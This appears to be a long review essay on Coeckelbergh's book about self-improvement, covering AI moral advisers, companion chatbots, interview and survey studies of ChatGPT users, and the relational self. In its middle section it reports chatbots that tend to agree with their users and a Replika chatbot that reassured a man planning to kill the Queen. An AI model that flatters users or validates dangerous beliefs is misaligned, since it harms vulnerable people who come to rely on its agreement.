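Hughes is a prominent transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and he may have been glad to find an ally in Coeckelbergh. In the interview, Coeckelbergh sounds much less welcoming to transhumanism. Tilleczek's account falls in between. According to Tilleczek, Coeckelbergh thinks that giving up technology entirely is probably neither possible nor desirable, and that we should change how we relate to it. He could hold that view and still dislike most of what transhumanists hope for.

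Even Hughes reports one firm reservation, that shortcuts to enlightenment will not bring the benefits of the older and more arduous spiritual methods. AI moral advisers show why this might be so. Suppose the technician discovers that a colleague has falsified a result, asks an AI adviser what to do, and follows its advice to report him. She has done the right thing. But she may be no better at judging such cases than before, and the next time she will have to ask again. If good judgement comes from practice, an adviser that spares her the practice also keeps her from acquiring it. (An adviser that asked her questions and left the answer to her would do less harm.)

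This argument is weaker when other people's safety is at stake. If a drug stops a man from hitting his children, they have no reason to care that he didn't earn his self-control. Easy methods can also work for modest aims, as in the San Francisco trial, where a few minutes of meditation a day was enough to lower stress. Coeckelbergh could fairly reply that lower stress is not enlightenment, but most people who download a meditation app are not looking for that.

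### Chatbots and the stories people tell about themselves

The book came out four months before ChatGPT. The description "I am many numbers" doesn't fit chatbots very well, because a user and a chatbot exchange words: she can describe herself at any length and get an interpretation back. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) divides the relations that make up a self into three spheres and discusses companion chatbots under the innermost one, a person's relation to herself.

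Osler notes that people work out their life stories in conversation. Her sister will accept a story in which Osler is the bossy older sister, but would doubt one in which Osler is the quiet one. A chatbot can play a similar part. If someone tells a chatbot about a difficult conversation at work and it calls her brave, she may see the episode in a way she would not have thought of. Osler thinks this could help people who are lonely or too embarrassed to talk to another person.

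She also sees a risk of what the philosopher Eleanor Byrne calls narrative deference, where someone else takes authority over the story of an experience central to a person's life. Osler thinks users are prone to defer to chatbots because they treat them partly as companions and partly as impartial machines. Suppose the technician's chatbot tells her that perfectionism is causing her exhaustion. She may come to believe this, even though she had correctly thought she was exhausted because the laboratory was a person short.

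Chatbots also give biased replies because developers train them on text full of social prejudices. Osler fears that these replies will nudge people from marginalised groups towards more conventional stories about themselves.

She also worries that users have too much control. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone can get one to confirm almost any story. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot had reassured him about his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis.

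A person can suffer from too much deference and too much control at the same time. For example, she might tell a chatbot her version of events, get it back in calmer and more fluent language, and believe it more firmly because it now seems to come from somebody else. A sister who doubted her account would help her more.

Osler relies on arguments and individual cases, while Kvietkute and Ness, two researchers at the University of Bergen, interviewed ChatGPT users. They spoke with eleven women and five men in Norway, all aged 20 to 25, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. They found the participants through posters on a university campus and took only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflective or emotionally meaningful purposes.

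One participant had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked ChatGPT whether its patterns made sense. Another asked, "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?" This is close to the monk telling his thoughts to a superior who expected obedience, except that ChatGPT's users can end the conversation.

The participants were also less deferential than we might expect from Osler's argument. They liked seeing themselves in a new way, but several doubted that the interpretations were true. One complained that ChatGPT "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". Some found its sympathy comforting, and others dismissed it as fake.

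They also used ChatGPT to make decisions, asking about holidays, degree courses, political parties and whether particular sexual practices were normal, so some were already using it as a moral adviser. Many wanted only information or a list of arguments and made the choice themselves, but a few came closer to letting ChatGPT choose. One said, "Sometimes I just do what it says", because that was easier than thinking everything through.

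Kvietkute and Ness worry that this habit could gradually make people less inclined to think for themselves. Interviews about current habits cannot show whether that is happening. The study also cannot show how common any of this is, since all its participants already used ChatGPT for self-reflection.

The researchers also suggest that, because Norway has a strong welfare state, the tensions they found probably come from the technology rather than from insecurity. This would weaken Coeckelbergh's argument, which blames competition as much as machines. But they had no comparison group in a country with a weaker welfare state, and students in Norway also compete for grades and jobs.

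Some participants talked about ChatGPT in terms of productivity and were pleased that tasks which used to take hours now took minutes. One used the time saved to socialise for the rest of the day, which isn't really what Coeckelbergh means by the self-improvement imperative. Others asked ChatGPT small questions "instead of asking a friend", because it was easier than bothering someone.

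## What does he propose instead?

Coeckelbergh's alternative starts from what he calls the relational self. In chapter 6 he argues that who we are depends on other people, such as friends, and on society, technology and the natural environment. In chapter 7 he asks what kind of technology would suit such a self.

### The relational self

Coeckelbergh writes, in a passage that Amore quotes, that we "rightly want" to author our lives but can have only "a coauthorship or limited authorship" (p. 84). Suppose the technician stays late because her parents taught her never to leave a job half done. She didn't choose that upbringing, and her employer now profits from it. But she is still a coauthor of her life, because she can decide how much of that upbringing to pass on to the trainee she supervises.

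*The Intercepted Self* defines the relational self more fully. On this view, a person's interests and preferences come out of her dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools, and they keep changing as those dealings change. Western philosophers have often instead pictured the self as an enclosed "I" that already has fixed interests when it meets the world. The relational view still treats people as individuals and is meant to explain how they become individuals.

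Coeckelbergh also borrows a word from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who made "extimate" out of "external" and "intimate" (p. 81). Aydin, in *Extimate Technology* (2021), explains the idea through Lacan's account of early childhood. In that account, a small girl starts with no unified self and discovers one in her reflection, in other children's bodies and in what her parents tell her. This reverses Freud's view that the ego starts out closed and gradually opens up to other people. If her parents say she is a princess who will grow up beautiful and clever, she will spend her life trying to match that picture and never quite manage it. Later she takes in the language, laws and customs of her society, so even what feels most her own came from outside.

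Aydin, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thinks machines and medicine now do some of this too. He discusses the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, who needed a heart transplant and later developed cancer. Nancy's own heart had become a danger to him. A stranger's heart kept him alive, but only while doctors suppressed the immune system that had protected him. Nancy concluded that he had never been sealed off from the outside.

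Lacan is an awkward ally for Coeckelbergh, though. On Aydin's reading, other people make it possible for someone to have a self but also prevent her from ever being at one with it. If that is right, the feeling of falling short is older than capitalism, and a better society would not cure it. Coeckelbergh could still say that companies exploit the feeling and make it worse.

He is more hopeful when he compares the self to a plant. Living things, he writes, flourish "only in and through their connectedness with other beings" and their environment (p. 85). In Tilleczek's summary, he wants people to stop "working on the self" and think of "growth" instead (p. 80), because the self is not at our disposal as an artefact is, and trying to control it has become a source of anxiety. Here he departs from Foucault, who asked in a late interview why a person's life could not become a work of art. The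 plant comparison shifts attention from the self to its surroundings, much as a gardener with a sickly tomato plant checks the soil and the light.

### From the self to politics

In Coeckelbergh's metaphor, the soil is society. He concluded on WGTE that "you can't change the parts if you don't change the whole". In the book he makes the stronger claim that "true self-improvement is only possible if we end exploitative socioeconomic relations" (p. 99).

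Some of this follows from the relational self. If surroundings help to make a person, changing them is one way to change her, and it may work better than another round of exercises. But the technician's surroundings include her sister and the four people she works with as well as the economy. On the relational view, going back to Thursday dinners with her sister could change her, and so could a new colleague who takes over the extra samples. With an eight-hour day the technician would be sleeping, although by Marx's measure her employer would still be exploiting her.

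The line about parts and wholes doesn't close this gap. In one sense it is trivially true, since changing a part also changes the whole. Coeckelbergh also told WGTE that the dependence runs both ways: what I am is what the environment is, "and vice versa". So if the technician stops answering messages at night, she changes the surroundings of everyone who used to get a reply. This supports starting with oneself at least as much as starting with society.

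Coeckelbergh can argue from the relational self to ending exploitation only if he adds that the economy undoes smaller improvements, as it sometimes does. If the drug company hires the new colleague, a rival that keeps its staff on ten-hour days could undercut it, and a year later the post could disappear. No technician can fix this alone, and perhaps no single company can either. This is the best argument for his remark that rather than helping the rats, "we have to do something about the rat race" (p. 101).

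But even this case supports less than he claims. A law limiting working hours in every laboratory would stop the rival from undercutting, and the owners would still keep their surplus. Competition may also reverse a cut in working hours, but it has less influence on whether someone listens to her sister. Coeckelbergh would need evidence that gains in families, friendships and individual workplaces regularly fail to last.

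He could instead emphasize the word "true". Perhaps someone who becomes calmer and kinder in an exploitative society has learned to cope with it but has not truly improved. But Socrates lived in a city that depended on slaves, and Epictetus, one of the Stoics the book draws on, was born into slavery. If exploitation rules out true self-improvement, neither of them achieved any, and it is hard to see why Coeckelbergh recommends the ancient quest for self-knowledge.

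If society has made people competitive and self-absorbed, they seem poorly equipped to end the exploitation. Marx raised this difficulty in 1845, objecting that those who explain people by their circumstances forget that people change circumstances, and that "the educator must himself be educated". His answer was that people change themselves by changing their circumstances. Coeckelbergh's answer is similar. According to Hughes, he argues that collective action for social change makes us better people. The technician who finally calls the union, for example, may gain some courage and find that three colleagues were lying awake too.

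That is a good answer, but it means that some self-improvement comes before exploitation ends, so the sentence on page 99 cannot be right as written. He is more careful elsewhere. He told WGTE that if we work on the whole, "there's more chance" of a better kind of self-improvement, and according to Hughes, he says that a free and equal society would make improvement easier for everyone. The idea of the relational self is enough to support this weaker claim.

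### Technologies that tell other stories

Coeckelbergh doesn't want people to give up technology. Instead, on his page for the book, he calls for "narrative technologies" that help them tell better stories about themselves. According to Amore's summary of chapter 7, technologies shape what we do, the stories we tell and the meaning we find in our lives. If we don't like the current story, we should write another one, about technology and with it.

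The theory behind this comes from Paul Ricœur, whose *Time and Narrative* (1983–85) is about how stories make sense of time. Ricœur described three stages. Readers first bring to the story some understanding of how people act. The plot then arranges people, motives and events that had little to do with one another into an ordered whole, leading to an ending readers can accept. Afterwards, readers go back to their own lives and see them a little differently.

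Coeckelbergh and the philosopher Wessel Reijers argued that technologies can arrange events in much the same way. In one of their examples, adjusting a car's mirrors makes sense only as part of driving. The technician's ring shows the three stages more clearly. First, she already knows what a bad night is. The app then puts her late dinner, her pulse and the time she woke in order, and gives the night an ending, a score of 62. Finally, the following Thursday, she sees dinner with her sister as the start of a bad night.

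On this theory, technologies differ in how actively they arrange events. An old bridge mostly appears in stories that people tell, whereas a video game keeps shaping the plot while someone plays. Technologies also differ in how close they stay to real people. Coeckelbergh and Reijers place electronic trading at the most distant end, because its characters are funds and markets, and a producer who can no longer sell his goods at the new price is not seen. They worry that this distance is moral as well as social.

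In this theory, the sleep score is close to electronic trading. The app does most of the arranging of events into a story, and the characters are the "restless sleeper" and the average woman of her age. The story leaves out the manager who decided not to replace a colleague. The theory therefore gives some idea of what a better technology would do. Suppose everyone in the laboratory entered their hours in a shared log, next to the number of samples and the number of people there to test them. The log would cover the same weeks of tiredness as the ring, but its plot would be that the laboratory is one person short, and her colleagues would be among the characters.

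This is still only a partial guide. A story can stay close to real people and still be nasty, as gossip about an absent colleague can be. The philosopher Galen Strawson also denies that everyone experiences life as a story. A person who lives contentedly from one episode to the next doesn't need a better narrative, though she might still welcome the new colleague.

Coeckelbergh gives a further reason not to expect too much from the technology alone. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *What I mean when I talk about ‘LLMs in the lifeworld’*, quotes a passage from the book in which Coeckelbergh borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. He called these activities language games and held that they belong to a shared way of living, or form of life. Coeckelbergh says the same of technology. When he searches with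 AI, the search is part of cooking, playing music or doing research, each with its own rules and habits. AI draws on those habits through data, and people rely on them again when they interpret the results.

If so, people may use the same app differently in different places. Among friends, a feature for sharing sleep scores might prompt someone to ask what is wrong. In a laboratory where everyone wants the next promotion, people would probably use it to compete over their scores. The shared log could also become competitive if the manager used it to find out who left first. Chapter 7 therefore depends on chapter 6, because a technology meant to connect people needs an activity in which they are not already competing.

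### How much of this is practical?

Hughes reports that Coeckelbergh's concrete suggestions include political action, a new global identity beyond nationalism, apps that do more to connect people, and experiments with intentional communities, whose members choose to live together according to shared values. Hughes thinks the apps are much more likely than a wave of communes.

Parts of the app proposal already exist. According to *AI-Mediated Self*, designers of tracking tools have responded to the anxiety these tools can cause by adding feedback from other users and building tracking into group routines, so that people support one another. The review also describes research on Second Life, a virtual world where users built avatars and tried out other genders and relationships. The researchers called this a technology of the self in Foucault's sense. These users were telling different stories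 about themselves with a machine years before the book, mostly with other people.

Intentional communities are riskier than they sound. Cassian's monastery was one. Its members had left the competition for money and status, and they worked on themselves together, under a superior to whom they gave up their own wills. A sect forms its members very thoroughly. The idea of the relational self offers no protection against these risks, because it describes how relations form people but gives no standard for judging which relations are good.

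Coeckelbergh sees the danger. Hughes reports his warning against utopian and totalitarian projects that would replace engineering the self with engineering society. His own image makes the warning necessary, since plants in good soil usually have a gardener, who also decides what counts as a weed. (Hughes was reminded of *Mrs. Davis*, a television series about an app that rewards its users for good deeds and becomes so popular that it takes over the world.)

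Hughes's main criticism is that the book offers "little practical advice". Much of the advice it does offer comes with a qualification that weakens it. Coeckelbergh advises readers to keep their technology but not let it overwhelm them, and to learn from wisdom traditions but avoid spiritual materialism, which means treating spiritual practice as one more thing to acquire. Hughes finds that the conclusions "work better as moral meditations than as a self-help guide". Tilleczek also suspects that the popular format made the solutions less precise.

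*Self-Improvement* argues against self-help, so it is understandable that it isn't a self-help guide, but its vagueness about politics is harder to excuse. When the interviewer for the Blog of the APA asked what better stories our technologies could tell, Coeckelbergh said the question was difficult to answer in the abstract. He added that the stories should recognise that people depend on one another and on nature, and that the details "must be developed in a collective and preferably democratic way".

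Coeckelbergh has some reason to leave this to others. If he wrote everyone's new story for them, he would be doing the social engineering he warns against, and the technician's colleagues know better than he does what their log should record. But he could have said how they might decide. Someone has to own the log and settle who may read it, and the staff might vote for the league table. Trade unions, works councils and cooperatives have long experience with such questions, and a chapter on how one of them chose or refused a technology would have answered much of Hughes's complaint.

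### Do relations with AI form the self?

Coeckelbergh includes technology among the things a self depends on, so relations with AI help form the self. But they don't necessarily do what relations with people do. *The Intercepted Self* contrasts a human assistant, who has her own life and point of view, with an AI assistant, which exists only in relation to its user's situation and in effect answers from within the user's perspective. Drawing on Sartre, the paper suggests that we become selves partly by being visible to someone else, which is why shame helps form us even though it does harm. When the technician cancels dinner, her sister loses an evening and may say so, whereas an AI assistant loses nothing.

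*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) also describes an unequal partnership. The user brings continuity, memory and identity, while the AI companion brings availability, responsiveness and some variation. In Coeckelbergh's terms, the companion is a coauthor that is always available but has no story of its own.

Many users nevertheless feel close to such systems. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used text-based AI socially, three quarters of them mainly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. In one question, respondents chose one of seven pairs of circles to show how far the AI overlapped with their own self, which is a very direct way to ask about the relational self. Sahandi and Banks sorted respondents by their patterns of answers into five groups, from people who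 treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it.

People could reach deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind. Members of groups with closer bonds felt more strongly that the AI met their need for care and belonging, yet the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Coeckelbergh would expect roughly this result if an AI companion comforts people without changing the rest of their surroundings. But selection is a problem here too, since lonely people may have sought out closer bonds.

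Usefulness and intimacy also went together in the survey, though one might have expected a trade-off. Sahandi and Banks explain this with self-expansion theory, which holds that people get close to others partly to add to their own abilities and perspectives. This should worry Coeckelbergh more than the loneliness figures, because if people value a partner for what it adds to them, a relational self can be as preoccupied with self-improvement as an isolated one, and companies can sell it partners for that purpose.

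He also needs a way to tell a coauthor from a ghostwriter. *The Intercepted Self* offers a possible test, taken from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A willing addict and an unwilling addict both take the drug, but only the willing one endorses his desire for it, so the act is more fully his own. Suppose an assistant declines an invitation on the technician's behalf. If she thinks about it and agrees, the refusal is hers. The test works less well over time, because people's preferences adapt to what they do. After six months of declined invitations, she may sincerely prefer to stay at home.
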